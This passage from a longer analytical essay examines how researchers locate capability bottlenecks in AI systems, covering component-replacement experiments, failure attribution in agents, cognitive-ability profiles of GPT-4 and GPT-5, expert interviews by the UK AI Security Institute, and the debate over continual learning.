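Components may interact less in real systems than in this one. If the three captioning components were independent, the improvements from correcting each one would multiply. The reported figures give factors of 1.176, 1.026 and 1.273, which predict 88.8% satisfactory captions with all three corrected. The actual figure was 86.9%, so on average the improvements combined roughly as they would if the components were independent, despite the odd results for some photographs.

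Testing every combination becomes impractical as the number of components grows, because three components have eight combinations but ten have 1,024. Researchers can instead test each component alone and then the pairs they have reason to think depend on each other.

### Locating failures in AI agents

Recent systems are harder to divide into parts. In an AI agent, a language model chooses a series of actions, such as searching the web or running code, and some systems have several agents working together. The order of the steps varies between attempts, so there may be no fixed component to replace. Researchers have instead asked which step caused a particular attempt to fail.

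Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, give this question a precise form. Let τ be the record of an attempt, and let Z(τ) equal 1 if the attempt failed and 0 if it succeeded. Let τ^(i,t) be the same attempt with the mistake by agent i at step t corrected. The mistake is decisive if

Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ^(i,t)) = 0

In other words, correcting it turns failure into success. If several mistakes meet this condition, the earliest one gets the blame.

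This resembles replacing a component, except that the later actions are also corrected. In the captioning experiments, the later components ran as they were. Suppose an agent misreads a web page at step 3 and would have got the arithmetic wrong at step 9 anyway. Under this definition, the decisive error is at step 3, even though correcting the reading alone would not have saved the attempt. Choosing the earliest error shifts blame further towards early steps.

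Zhang and colleagues collected 184 failures from 127 systems that were trying to answer practical questions, many of which required web browsing. Three experts read the records and judged which mistake was responsible. This took them about 84 hours, or nearly half an hour per failure, and each was unsure about 15% to 30% of their answers. The task was hard partly because more than one agent had often made mistakes, and the experts had to decide which was the most serious, which was partly a matter of opinion.

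The researchers then tested whether language models could do the same job. The best method for naming the responsible agent was right 53.5% of the time, and the best for finding the exact step was right 14.2% of the time. On the one hand-designed system, which had long records, the best result for finding the step was 8.77%. The tests included OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek R1, which were strong models at the start of 2025 but are well behind current ones. Newer methods may do better, such as *RAFFLES*, a 2025 method for attributing faults in language-model systems.

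Even a perfect method of this kind would not identify a bottleneck by itself. It finds only the bad step, which could come from poor search, careless reading or a lost instruction. Someone would still have to group the errors by the ability behind them, improve that ability and run the tasks again. The new runs should include tasks that the system already completes. Zhang and colleagues' data contain only failures, so they cannot show whether a repair would spoil attempts that now succeed, as some corrections to the captioning system did.

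### Slide decks and the reverse salient

Most users of AI products can't replace a component, but sometimes a company releases a better one and they can see what changes. Mollick's essay on One Useful Thing gives Google's image generator Nano Banana Pro as an example. He argues that for over a year language models had been able to read the sources for a slide presentation, choose the main points and summarise them with few invented facts, but were held back by their limited ability to draw the slides.

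Mollick gave his book to Claude, Anthropic's language model, and asked for a summary slide deck, which Claude built by writing code. He then gave the same task to NotebookLM, a Google application that combines the Gemini language model with the image generator Nano Banana Pro and draws each slide as a single image. In further tests, he asked for dense decks in various styles, including one based on 1980s punk, and was impressed by the results. He concluded that image generation had been the bottleneck for presentations and much other visual work.

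Mollick calls such an obstacle a reverse salient, a term from the historian of technology Thomas Hughes. In military language, a reverse salient is a part of the front line that has fallen behind the rest. Hughes applied the idea to growing technological systems, in which one lagging part holds back the others and so attracts inventors' attention.

His best-known example, described in *Networks of Power* (1983), is the direct-current electricity of the 1880s. Thomas Edison's stations supplied current at the low voltage that lamps needed, which made it uneconomic to send far. The power a wire loses as heat is I²R, where I is the current and R is the wire's resistance. Delivering the same power at a tenth of the voltage takes ten times the current, so the same wire loses a hundred times as much power. Thicker copper wires reduced the loss but were expensive, so a station could serve only nearby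 streets, however good its generators and lamps were.

Edison's three-wire system saved copper and eased the problem. The lasting solution was alternating current, because transformers could raise its voltage for transmission and lower it again for the customer. It required a different kind of system, with new generators and, eventually, new motors. An engineer who tested the direct-current system by improving one part at a time would not have found this solution. Likewise, any component test can find the weakest part of an existing design but not a better design.

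The way AI systems made slides also changed, from writing code to drawing pictures, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement came from better images. Nano Banana Pro combined a better image generator with a language model that directed it and looked up information. Mollick's comparison also involved a different company's language model and a different application. Any of these differences could have improved the deck.

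He gives no success rates from before or after the change, only examples he chose. These are good evidence that image generation had become adequate for a kind of slide it couldn't make before, but weak evidence about how often people could use the resulting decks.

At the time, users also couldn't edit the slides, a serious practical fault that Mollick expected to be fixed soon. Suppose each slide has a 98% chance of being right and errors are independent. A 20-slide deck then has a 67% chance of having no errors (0.98^20). In the other third of cases, someone with an ordinary slide file can correct a wrong number in a minute, but someone with a picture has to generate the slide again and check that nothing else has changed. For a presentation full of numbers, the duller deck made with code might have been more useful.

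A proper test would keep the text of the slides the same and produce them in four ways: with code, with an older image generator, with the new one, and with a human designer as a reference. Users would then say which decks they would present, and the researchers would record how long any corrections took. Repeating the test with editable slides would show whether editing had become the bottleneck.

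The vision experiments don't support a rule as strong as Mollick's claim that "a system is only as functional as its worst components". In the scene program, replacing the region labels with less accurate ones improved overall performance. In the captioning system, correcting any one of the three components increased the number of satisfactory captions, which could not happen if only the worst component mattered.

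### What kept people involved in the Cochrane reviews

In the otto-SR study, software takes over tasks that people normally do, which is the reverse of the vision experiments. Cao first tested each task separately. The screening comparison covered 32,357 citations from five reviews, and the data extraction comparison covered 4,495 data points from 495 studies. A third test, on 345 studies, covered judgements of whether a study's methods might have biased its results. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, otto-SR scored 0.98 and 0.95 with two of the standard checklists and 0.74 with the third.

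According to otto-SR's promotional page, *Automating Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models*, Gemini 2.0 Flash converted the articles into text, GPT-4.1 screened them and o3-mini-high extracted the data. Because each task used a different model, researchers could have upgraded one model at a time to see how the final reviews changed, much as Nushi and colleagues did with captions.

The trial on twelve Cochrane reviews came closest to testing the whole job. The workflow went through 146,276 citations and found 114 eligible studies, compared with 64 in the original reviews. It wrongly excluded a median of zero studies per review. The updated analyses produced newly significant results in two reviews and removed a significant result in one.

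But Cao reports that two people reviewed every discrepancy and that the analyses used data they had verified. The promotional page reproduces an earlier abstract, which concluded that language models could conduct and update reviews "autonomously". The later description doesn't support that word, because the software and its human checkers produced the final results together. Some of the checking probably served to validate the study, and routine use might need less of it, but the results don't show how accurate the reviews would have been without it.

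Mollick argues that the unopened files and unsent emails ruled out full automation. Closing those gaps would have left more than 99% of the errors in place, so almost any other repair that removed a noticeable share of errors would have improved accuracy more. Closing them would also have left the two checkers in place, which matters if usefulness means doing without people.

A replacement experiment could show how much these gaps matter. An assistant would only fetch the missing files and write to the authors, and the researchers would compare the reviews done with and without this help, looking at the medical conclusions as well as the number of errors. Most missing data would probably change very little, but a single large unpublished trial can reverse a review's result.

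## Cognitive profiles of GPT-4 and GPT-5

A replacement experiment needs a system with separate parts, and a single large language model has none that a person could take over. Researchers have instead diagnosed such models with a method from psychology, testing them on a list of basic abilities and looking for low scores. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) tests OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) and GPT-5 (2025) this way. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of a well-educated adult. On its scale, where 100% means AGI, GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%.

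### Ten abilities at 10% each

The list of abilities comes from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which underlies most major human intelligence tests. Psychologists built the theory from over a century of factor analysis, a statistical method that finds groups of tests on which people's scores rise and fall together. If people who remember word lists well also tend to remember stories well, but are no quicker than others at simple tasks, then memory and speed are probably separate abilities. At the top of the theory is a general factor that all the tests share, followed by broad abilities such as memory, and then dozens of narrow ones.

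Hendrycks and colleagues adapted ten broad abilities for machines and gave each 10% of the total score. They did not give extra weight to reasoning about unfamiliar problems, which predicts people's performance on many other mental tests, because they doubted that it does the same for AI systems. They chose equal weights because they were uncertain which abilities matter most, and they accept that other weights could be reasonable.

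| Ability (10 points each) | What the tests cover | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history, culture | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Spelling, comprehension, essays, proofreading | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Logic, finding rules, planning, other people's beliefs | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Holding and changing text, sounds and images | 2 | 4 |
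| Long-term memory storage | Keeping new information for later sessions | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Producing ideas quickly, recalling facts without inventing them | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Understanding and making images and video | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm, music | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Reading, writing, sums, reaction times | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27 | 57 |

The 30-point gain is very uneven. At least 12 points came from tasks with images and sound, which GPT-4 as tested couldn't handle at all. Mathematics and reasoning contributed another 13. Memory storage, memory retrieval and speed contributed none.

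A model can score zero on an ability it partly has, because many of the tests are pass or fail. To earn the four points for not inventing facts, a model must invent them on fewer than 5% of the questions in the SimpleQA benchmark. To earn the two points for visual reasoning, it must score above 80% on each of five benchmarks, so a model with 79% on all five would get the same zero as one that guessed.

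The zero for long-term memory storage is more literal. A tester shows the model something like a phone number or a 3,000-word story, then asks about it in a new session after the equivalent of 48 hours of other experience, with outside tools turned off. A model that keeps no notes and whose weights stay fixed between sessions can't pass, however capable it is otherwise. A harness that saved notes and later showed the model the relevant ones could pass some of these tests, so a product built on GPT-5 might score higher than GPT-5 by itself.

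Most of these tests also measure recall. Two of the ten points require the model to apply something it learned earlier, such as a user's comma preference or a procedure for cleaning up data. None of the ten depends on whether the model does a job better after a month of practice, and a system could remember every phone number without improving at its work. Yet Hendrycks and colleagues treat the low score as a failure of continual learning, which means lasting improvement from experience after deployment, without loss of earlier abilities.

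### Capability contortions

Hendrycks and colleagues call memory storage "perhaps the most significant bottleneck" and compare a mind to an engine whose power depends on its weakest components. They infer this bottleneck from GPT-5's low score on memory storage and from the difficulties they expect a system without memory to have. They didn't test whether GPT-5 does better with a long-term memory. They also say that their score doesn't directly predict automation, so it's unclear how much the lack of memory reduces usefulness.

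They argue that people underestimate such gaps because other abilities compensate for them. They call a workaround that makes a system look more general than it is a "capability contortion". One example is using a long context, the text a model can take in at once, in place of memory. A programmer can put a whole codebase into the context instead of expecting the model to remember it from last week. They object that this workaround is expensive, can overload the model's attention, and fails when a task depends on days or weeks of accumulated information.

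Suppose an assistant with a million-word context receives 50,000 words of messages and documents each working day, and answers one request a day with everything so far in view. After 20 days the context is full, and the assistant has processed 10.5 million words to make use of one million. Software can save and reuse some of that processing, and summaries can make room for new material but lose detail. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest a memory module that would keep adjusting the model's internal settings as it gains experience.

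The other contortion is using search in place of recall. A model that misremembers facts can look them up, a technique known as retrieval-augmented generation. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that this hides two weaknesses. The model can't reliably recall what it learned in training, and it has no memory that grows with its private experience. Searching a database of documents helps with the first weakness but is a poor substitute for the missing memory.

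These are good reasons not to credit a model with an ability it lacks, but weaker reasons to call the missing ability a bottleneck. If a search tool finds the right fact every time, better recall would make the system faster and cheaper but hardly more useful. A profile measured without tools can therefore exaggerate how much a gap limits a model in practice. People who build and study these systems disagree about how much missing memory limits their usefulness.

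### Fourati's stricter average

The total of 57% is an ordinary average, so full marks in mathematics can make up for having no memory. Fourati instead applies the power mean to the same ten abilities and averages it over exponents from −1 to 1:

(1/2) × ∫ M_p dp, from p = −1 to p = 1

This gives GPT-5 a score of 24% and GPT-4 a score of 7%. His ordinary average for GPT-5 is 58%, one point above the total in *A Definition of AGI*, but the difference hardly matters.

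The choice of average changes which improvements look worthwhile. In the 57% profile, raising memory storage from 0 to 30% adds 3 points to the ordinary average, and so does raising speed from 30% to 60%. With the geometric mean (p = 0), the memory improvement raises the overall score from about 15% to 54%, while the speed improvement raises it only to about 16%.

In a geometric mean of ten scores, doubling any one score multiplies the overall score by the tenth root of 2, or about 1.07. Raising speed from 30% to 60% is one doubling. Raising memory from zero to 30% would be infinitely many doublings, and a single zero makes the whole mean zero. Fourati avoids this by replacing zero with 0.000001. His equation uses scores from 0 to 100, but his results fit this floor on a scale from 0 to 1. On that scale, raising memory from the floor to 0.3 is about 18 doublings, which multiplies the overall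 score by roughly 3.5.

The size of the gain therefore depends heavily on the floor, a number chosen to keep the formula from breaking down. The table shows the 57% profile recalculated with three floors on the 0–1 scale.

| Floor that replaces zero | Geometric mean | After the memory repair | After the speed repair | Averaged from p = −1 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000001 | 15% | 54% | 16% | 23% |
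| 0.001 | 31% | 54% | 33% | 28% |
| 0.01 | 39% | 54% | 41% | 36% |

No realistic memory test could distinguish a score of 0.0001% from 1%. Yet changing the memory score from 0.0001% to 1% raises the geometric mean from 15% to 39%, more than half of the apparent benefit of repairing memory. Averaging over exponents reduces this sensitivity but doesn't remove it.

Memory is the better repair whichever of the three floors is used, so the ranking is more reliable than the size of the gain. But the ranking adds little to the original profile, because with equal weights any exponent below 1 favours repairs to the lowest score.

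### The comparison with ARC-AGI-2

Fourati supports his measure by comparing it with outside tests. On ARC-AGI-2, a benchmark of visual reasoning puzzles, two versions of GPT-5 scored about 18% and 10%, closer to GPT-5's 24% on his measure than to its ordinary average of 58%. GPT-4 scored about 6% on a different reasoning benchmark, close to its 7% on his measure. He takes this agreement as a sign that his measure describes general ability more faithfully than the ordinary average does.

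The agreement is probably a coincidence. ARC-AGI-2 puzzles don't require memory of earlier sessions, but the lack of that memory is the main reason GPT-5 scores low on his measure. GPT-5 would score about 58% if the measure left out memory storage and counted only the other nine abilities. Full marks for on-the-spot reasoning, the ability closest to what the puzzles test, would raise its full score by only about one point, so a model could solve every puzzle and still score about 24%.

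An appendix to Fourati's paper lists results from late 2025 in which Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 31.1% on ARC-AGI-2, compared with 4.9% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. He also applied his measure to 17 benchmarks, including ARC-AGI-2, and Gemini 3 Pro got 67%, more than twice its ARC-AGI-2 score and close to its ordinary average of about 72%. This set of tests had no zero scores, so the penalty from the stricter measure was much smaller.

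The two sets of tests cover different things, so the scores of 67% for Gemini 3 Pro and 24% for GPT-5 don't show how far apart the two models are. Fourati warns that a score of this kind covers only the abilities tested. His 17 benchmarks didn't test long-term memory storage, so a model without that ability could still do well.

### DeepMind's framework

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, Google DeepMind, March 2026) proposed another way to build profiles, using ten "faculties" drawn from psychology, neuroscience and cognitive science. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (a system's knowledge and control of its own thinking) and executive functions (which include planning and resisting impulses). The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several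 of the basic ones.

They propose to test each faculty with varied tasks that stay private so that developers can't train on them, and to have an independent party check the results. A representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education would do the same tasks under the same conditions. A system's score for a faculty would be the percentage of those adults it beats, so a score of 30% in memory would mean it did better than 30% of them. This gives every score a meaning and avoids the all-or-nothing thresholds of the earlier scheme.

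Few people could match a system that beat the median person in all ten faculties. If the faculties were independent, only one person in 1,024 would be above the median in all ten. The true share is higher because people who do well in one faculty tend to do well in others, but it is certainly below half. Percentiles also don't measure how much a weakness limits performance in a particular job. Someone in the bottom 10% for an ability may do a job perfectly well if it requires little of that ability.

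Burnell and colleagues also chose to test whole systems, including any built-in tools. They reason that models are becoming harder to separate from their software, and that testing a model alone is less informative about its performance in use. But a tool can invalidate a test, as when a system searches the web for a historical date in a test of memory. The researchers suggest deciding whether to allow tools for each test and giving human participants the same ones. Their scheme would count a memory module as part of the system, so a workaround might raise the memory score there but leave it at zero in the other scheme.

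Burnell and colleagues present cognitive profiles of hypothetical systems. Their paper describes large gaps in existing benchmarks, especially for learning, attention, metacognition and social cognition. They expect a system that plans poorly to struggle with long tasks, but say researchers still have to establish how each faculty relates to real work. They recommend testing a system on the actual job before deployment, and using the profile to explain its failures.

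### Matching profiles to jobs

Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026) estimated the abilities of AI systems, asked employees which abilities their work requires, and combined the two. Their study, *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks*, came from the University of Cambridge and Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology.

To estimate a model's abilities, the researchers first wrote a scale for each of 18 abilities, from 0 (a task doesn't need it) to 5 (a task needs a very high level of it). Because a raw score doesn't show how hard the questions were, they had two language models rate how much of each ability every question in a large set of existing benchmarks required. They dropped two abilities, attention with impulse control and remembering to do something later, because the two models' ratings didn't agree. They merged the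 remaining 16 into eight groups because questions that needed one ability often needed others too. The final set had 19,535 questions.

The researchers then had to decide how several abilities combine within one question. For each ability, take the margin m, which is the system's level minus the level the question requires. With K abilities required, the model calculates

z = α − (1/τ) × ln((1/K) × (e^(−τm_1) + … + e^(−τm_K)))

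and turns z into a chance of success, 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The constant α sets a baseline. This rule is a soft minimum. When τ is near zero it takes the ordinary average of the margins, and as τ grows it approaches the smallest margin, so that the weakest ability decides the result.

Suppose a question needs three abilities, and a system exceeds two of the requirements by 2 and falls short of the third by 2. With α = 0, averaging gives a 66% chance of success, the strict minimum gives 12%, and the soft minimum with τ = 1 gives 28%. Raising the weak ability to the required level increases the soft-minimum estimate from 28% to 70%, while an equal improvement in a strong ability has almost no effect. Unlike a power mean of the ability profile alone, this calculation includes the task's requirements.

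Prunty and colleagues chose τ = 1 based on a simulation, not on evidence of how real tasks behave. They created 20 artificial systems with known abilities, simulated their answers, and checked how well the method recovered those abilities with different values of τ. A value of 1 gave the best result for the ability that was hardest to recover. They acknowledge that the simulation couldn't test whether their assumptions were true, because the same assumptions were used to both produce and analyse the answers.

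The six real systems profiled, all from Google or OpenAI, had similar strengths and weaknesses. They were strongest in factual knowledge, language and social understanding, and weakest in planning actions, reasoning about how to use things, and object permanence (keeping track of things that are out of sight). Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest overall level. It scored 4.25 in planning actions, compared with 2.37 for the next best system, but was still weak in object permanence. The OpenAI models were GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5-nano and o4-mini, all small versions, so the results don't show what the company's strongest models could do.

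The lowest of these scores doesn't necessarily identify the bottleneck, because levels aren't meant to be comparable across abilities. A lower score for object permanence than for language, for example, doesn't establish that systems are worse at object permanence. The questions were also too easy to measure the strongest abilities well. No question reached level 5 in any of the eight groups, while the factual knowledge estimates for most systems were near 6. These high estimates depend partly on the statistical model's assumptions. Comparisons between systems on the same ability are more reliable.

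For the other half of the study, 410 employees in six kinds of work each chose the five activities most important to their job. For each activity, they imagined building a robot helper and divided 100 points among the five abilities the robot would need most. Planning, factual knowledge, working memory, language and procedural memory (knowing how to carry out a practised task) received the most points across nearly all activities. Answers from people recruited through companies closely matched those from people recruited online, so the weights probably don't depend much on how participants were recruited. But people may overlook abilities that every adult has, even though a machine may lack them.

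A system's suitability for an activity is the geometric mean of its abilities, weighted by these points. Prunty and colleagues report that on the simulated systems, the suitability rankings from recovered profiles correlated at 0.91 with the true rankings. The method picked the more suitable of two systems 90% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. All the systems had to share one baseline α for this to work, and when each had its own, the figures fell to 0.14 and 53%. These results show that the method can recover suitability scores defined by its own formula, but not how often a real system with a high score does the job well.

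The suitability score also penalizes a weak ability less than the soft minimum does. The study reports abilities as logarithms, and a geometric mean is an ordinary average of logarithms, so each point of strength in one ability offsets a point of weakness in another. If an activity depends equally on two abilities, a system with levels of 6 and 0 gets the same suitability score as one with 3 and 3. But on a question that requires level 2 of both, the soft minimum with α = 0 gives the first system a 21% chance of success and the second a 73% chance. Prunty and colleagues treat the choice of average as a separate decision and advise a stricter one for activities that need competence in every relevant ability. They present the scores as a guide to which uses are worth piloting, and the evidence doesn't support much more than that.

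### Whether human abilities are the right parts list

All three frameworks start with abilities that psychologists identified in people. A machine's abilities may not divide up the same way. People who remember stories well may also remember faces well because one brain system does both, while a language model might handle the two by unrelated means. Mental tests designed for people can also give misleading results for machines. Prunty and colleagues note that such tests are usually short and that close copies probably occur in training data. A model could pass a test of understanding other people's beliefs by matching it to familiar examples, and then fail in a new situation.

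The Cattell-Horn-Carroll list may also omit abilities that nearly all adults share, such as knowing that a cup still exists inside a closed cupboard. The list comes from factor analysis of differences between people, and shared abilities produce few differences.

Hendrycks and colleagues reply that people are the only existing example of general intelligence. This is a good answer if the goal is to compare machines with people, since a system that can't remember last week lacks something people have, however it works internally. Burnell and colleagues concede that some human abilities probably won't matter for machines, and that machines will probably have abilities people don't. They measure what a system can do without assuming how it does it. For example, they don't separate short-term from long-term memory, because that division may be peculiar to the human brain, and measure only how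 well a system keeps track of information over time. Prunty and colleagues define abilities by what tasks require, which lets them describe jobs and machines in the same terms.

These replies justify using human abilities to describe what a system can do. Diagnosis is harder, because different lists can attribute the same failure to different abilities. When a model invents a fact, Hendrycks and colleagues count it as poor memory retrieval. In DeepMind's scheme it could equally be poor metacognition, since a system that recognised the limits of its knowledge would say it didn't know. A profile alone therefore can't show whether the failure would be fixed by improving the model's recall or by teaching it when to decline.

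Researchers could choose between lists of abilities by testing which best predicts performance. They could profile a group of systems with each list, use the profiles to predict which systems would complete a set of real jobs, and compare those predictions with ones based on a single overall score. A list that predicted no better than the overall score would be of little use to a forecaster. To find a bottleneck, researchers would also have to change one ability, for instance by adding a memory store, and check whether performance improved most on the jobs thought to depend on memory.

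## Expert interviews and the dispute over continual learning

GPT-5 scored zero on long-term memory storage, but that score doesn't measure how much the gap limits its usefulness. Another way to look for a bottleneck is expert elicitation, which here means asking the people who build and study AI systems what is missing. Interviews are inexpensive and can cover abilities that have no good test, but they produce opinions, which then have to be compared with what happens later.

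### The AI Security Institute's list

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI systems, carried out an exercise of this kind in 2025. In *Understanding AI Trajectories*, Heitmann, Hinrichsen and colleagues (2025) asked what separated the systems of September 2025 from AI that could automate most cognitive work. They reviewed the literature, interviewed experts inside and outside the institute, and held a workshop with its research unit. They then chose eight indicators of progress on the limitations they found, and listed further evidence relevant to each one.

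AISI's public summary, *Mapping the limitations of current AI systems*, groups the eight under six headings. The last column of the table gives a judgement of how things stood by October 2026.

| Limitation | Evidence that would show progress | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks whose results are hard to check | Officially judged wins in contests that a computer can't grade, such as some essay prizes | No clear verdict |
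| Tasks that take people a long time | Longer time horizons, in software and beyond it; signs that a model deliberately keeps itself on task | Partly met |
| Complex environments | Better results in field tests, such as running a small business | Not met early in the year |
| Reliability | Better scores on long reasoning problems and on tests for invented facts | Partly met |
| Adaptability | Better use of long conversations; models that update their own weights outside the laboratory | Partly met |
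| Original insight | AI hypotheses that hold up more often; AI-written papers in leading journals | Partly met |

Progress is clearest on long tasks. AISI wrote in 2025 that people kept an advantage on tasks of more than a few hours. The strongest systems of 2026 succeed half the time on much longer software tasks in tests by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. In AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, success on hour-long software tasks rose from under 5% in late 2023 to over 40%. AISI had also asked whether the trend holds outside software, but these results cover only software tasks.

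The evidence on reliability and complex environments is less encouraging. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, reported that simple errors could still derail AI systems during projects with many steps, and that the systems still made false statements and did worse in real conditions than in pre-release tests. AISI's example of a field test was Anthropic's Project Vend, in which Claude ran a vending machine and failed to make a profit. One profitable machine would be progress, but AISI set no threshold for meeting this indicator or most of the others.

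The 2026 essay *What are the real problems of continual learning?*, by the AI researcher Andrew Lampinen, notes that language models have recently appeared to achieve original insights. But in a test that year, AI agents ran two research projects, and the scientists who had posed the questions rejected both results.

The essay-prize indicator is hard to use because a contest that bars machine-written entries can't show what machines can write. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), a July review, fits AISI's general picture. It finds that AI is rapidly overtaking experts on well-defined tasks with clear measures of success, while people keep an advantage in novelty and in long work that has to be reliable. However, some of its evidence predates several generations of models. Its figure for office work comes from a 2024 paper, in which the best agents completed about 30% of tasks in a simulated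 software company.

### How the choice of experts shapes the answer

AISI mostly interviewed people who believed that further scaling of language models would be enough to reach artificial general intelligence. It chose them because it wanted to study barriers in the relatively near future, and it warned that the report does not represent the full range of expert opinion. The interviewees' confidence in scaling is therefore a result of how AISI chose them rather than a finding.

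This choice probably favoured shortfalls on the path developers are already following, such as failing at long tasks or giving wrong answers too often. People who think language models are the wrong design would probably have named other obstacles. Some interviewees thought general intelligence would be impossible without continual learning, which current systems have no obvious built-in way to do by themselves. That would be a notable concession if they were among the majority who expect scaling to suffice.

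Interviewees agreed more about original scientific insights, and most considered AI's failure to produce them a major shortcoming. AISI concluded that AI needs further advances on all fronts before it can reliably automate most cognitive work. If so, every shortcoming on the list must be fixed, but the list doesn't show which fix would help most.

Experts may also name whatever has recently attracted attention. In 22 transcripts from the interview study *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), participants discussed milestones or evidence that would change their minds. Coding ability came up eight times and a large boost to researchers' productivity three times. Several participants cited time horizons, a measure METR had introduced about five months before the interviews. The measure may be popular because it is informative, or because it was new and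 easy to quote. AISI's summary likewise came out four months after a widely read essay on continual learning, so experts who agreed that continual learning is important may not have reached that view independently.

An earlier list of this kind came from a 2009 workshop that mapped milestones toward human-level AI (HLAI). *Alternative Techniques for Mapping Paths to HLAI* (2019) praised the workshop as the only systematic effort of its kind, but objected that it produced milestones with no route between them and that ten years of progress had made the result less relevant. To find a bottleneck, researchers need to know which advances depend on which others, and a list of milestones doesn't show that.

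### What counts as continual learning

Several existing techniques resemble continual learning but don't necessarily produce lasting improvement from experience. Suppose an AI assistant prepares invoices for a firm that bills travel separately, and one morning someone corrects it for combining travel with other charges. The correction stays in its context, so it gets the afternoon's invoices right. The next day it starts a new session and makes the same mistake. A long context delays this loss but doesn't prevent it.

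The assistant could instead write "bill travel separately" in a file and read the file each morning. The note lasts, but it counts as learning only if it improves the work, and an assistant with a thousand notes may overlook the one it needs. With retraining, the developer might release a new model in the autumn that is better at invoices in general but has never encountered this firm.

Researchers disagree about where to draw the line. Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, in *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, distinguish three levels: learning within a session, learning through an external store such as a memory file, and learning that changes the system's own parameters. They describe a system by its internal state z after turn t of session s, and its answer to a request x is a draw from

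p(· | z_{s,t}, x)

In a frozen system z never changes, so the same request always has the same distribution of answers, while in a continual learner z carries past experience forward. Their definition excludes one-off fine-tuning by a user and new releases by the developer, because in those cases the system isn't adapting on its own. Oxford AIGI's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* uses a narrower definition that counts only changes to the model's weights, not stored memories.

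The narrower definition makes sense for safety, since a harmful document is easier to delete than a harmful pattern in the weights. For judging usefulness, it is better to ask whether the work improves and stays improved, whatever the mechanism. Some of the public dispute comes from mixing the two definitions. Someone who says memory files will solve continual learning may expect the same products as someone who says it needs a new architecture.

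### Patel's argument

Much of the dispute began with *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*, an essay by the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel (Dwarkesh Podcast, June 2025). Patel had spent perhaps a hundred hours trying to get language models to help produce his show. He used them to rewrite transcripts, pick clips to post and draft essays with him. These short, self-contained tasks, with text as both input and output, should have suited the models well, but he rated the results 5 out of 10.

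Patel blamed the model's lack of improvement more than its initial skill level. A new human editor may also be mediocre, but editors notice what went wrong, learn what the audience likes and get better. He thinks people are valuable mainly for this reason, more than for their raw intelligence. A user can adjust a model's instructions, but in his experience the model then improves far less than an employee would.

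To explain why instructions fall short, he imagines teaching the saxophone to a series of students. Each student makes one attempt and is sent away at the first mistake, and the next has to play after reading notes on what went wrong. He argues that no notes would be good enough for this to work. He thinks reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, could teach an editor's skills, but someone would have to build a practice environment for every small part of the job. Models did pick up his style during a session, and their suggestions became good after he had rewritten a few bad paragraphs, but they lost this when the session ended. Automatic summaries preserve some of what the models picked up, but the coding tool Claude Code would sometimes undo an improvement because the summary had left out the reason for it.

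Patel concluded that if AI progress stopped in June 2025, less than 25% of white-collar employment would disappear. Trenton Bricken, an Anthropic researcher, had argued on Patel's podcast that existing methods could automate white-collar work within five years even without further progress. Patel gave even odds that by 2028 an AI could do a small business's taxes from start to finish, and that by 2032 an AI could learn any white-collar job as easily as a person does.

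The argument combines three claims: models don't learn on the job, this is the main thing keeping them from replacing employees, and the problem will take years to solve. Patel's experience is good evidence for the first claim about the tools of 2025. It is weaker evidence for the second, since it comes from one user rating a few tasks that depend heavily on his own taste. The saxophone comparison also makes written notes look less useful than they would be in office work, because a firm can write down how it bills for travel, while nobody can write down how to shape a musical note with the lips. And unlike a beginner, a language model has already learned a great deal about writing before it reads Patel's instructions.

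Patel expected more gradual change in his later essays. In June he predicted a huge jump in the value of models once someone solved the problem, although he expected a broken early version first. In December 2025 he wrote on the Dwarkesh Podcast site that developers would probably release something called continual learning in 2026, that it would be real progress, and that human-level learning might take another five to ten years. He also noted, in a piece reposted as *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025), that developers were paying for special training in web browsers and Excel, and argued that this would be pointless if models were about to learn such things for themselves. His argument is suggestive, but a developer that expected a better method next year might still pay for Excel training to sell a better product this year.

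### Agreement and disagreement

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, broadly agreed, but his criticism was wider. On Patel's podcast in November 2025 he said that current models "generalize dramatically worse than people". A person who has made three mistakes with invoices often sees the principle behind them, while a system that generalises poorly may need hundreds of corrections. If Sutskever is right, letting models update after every conversation would not be enough, because each update would teach them too little. He thinks the problem can be solved, according to *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026).

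Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said in the summer of 2025 that there was some evidence that continual learning was "not as difficult as it seems", according to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*. His colleague Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. Their remarks dispute Patel's view of how long the gap will last, but not the claim that it matters. Amodei did not specify the evidence in the quoted remark. Both men work for a company that benefits from optimism about its products, though they may know of unpublished results.

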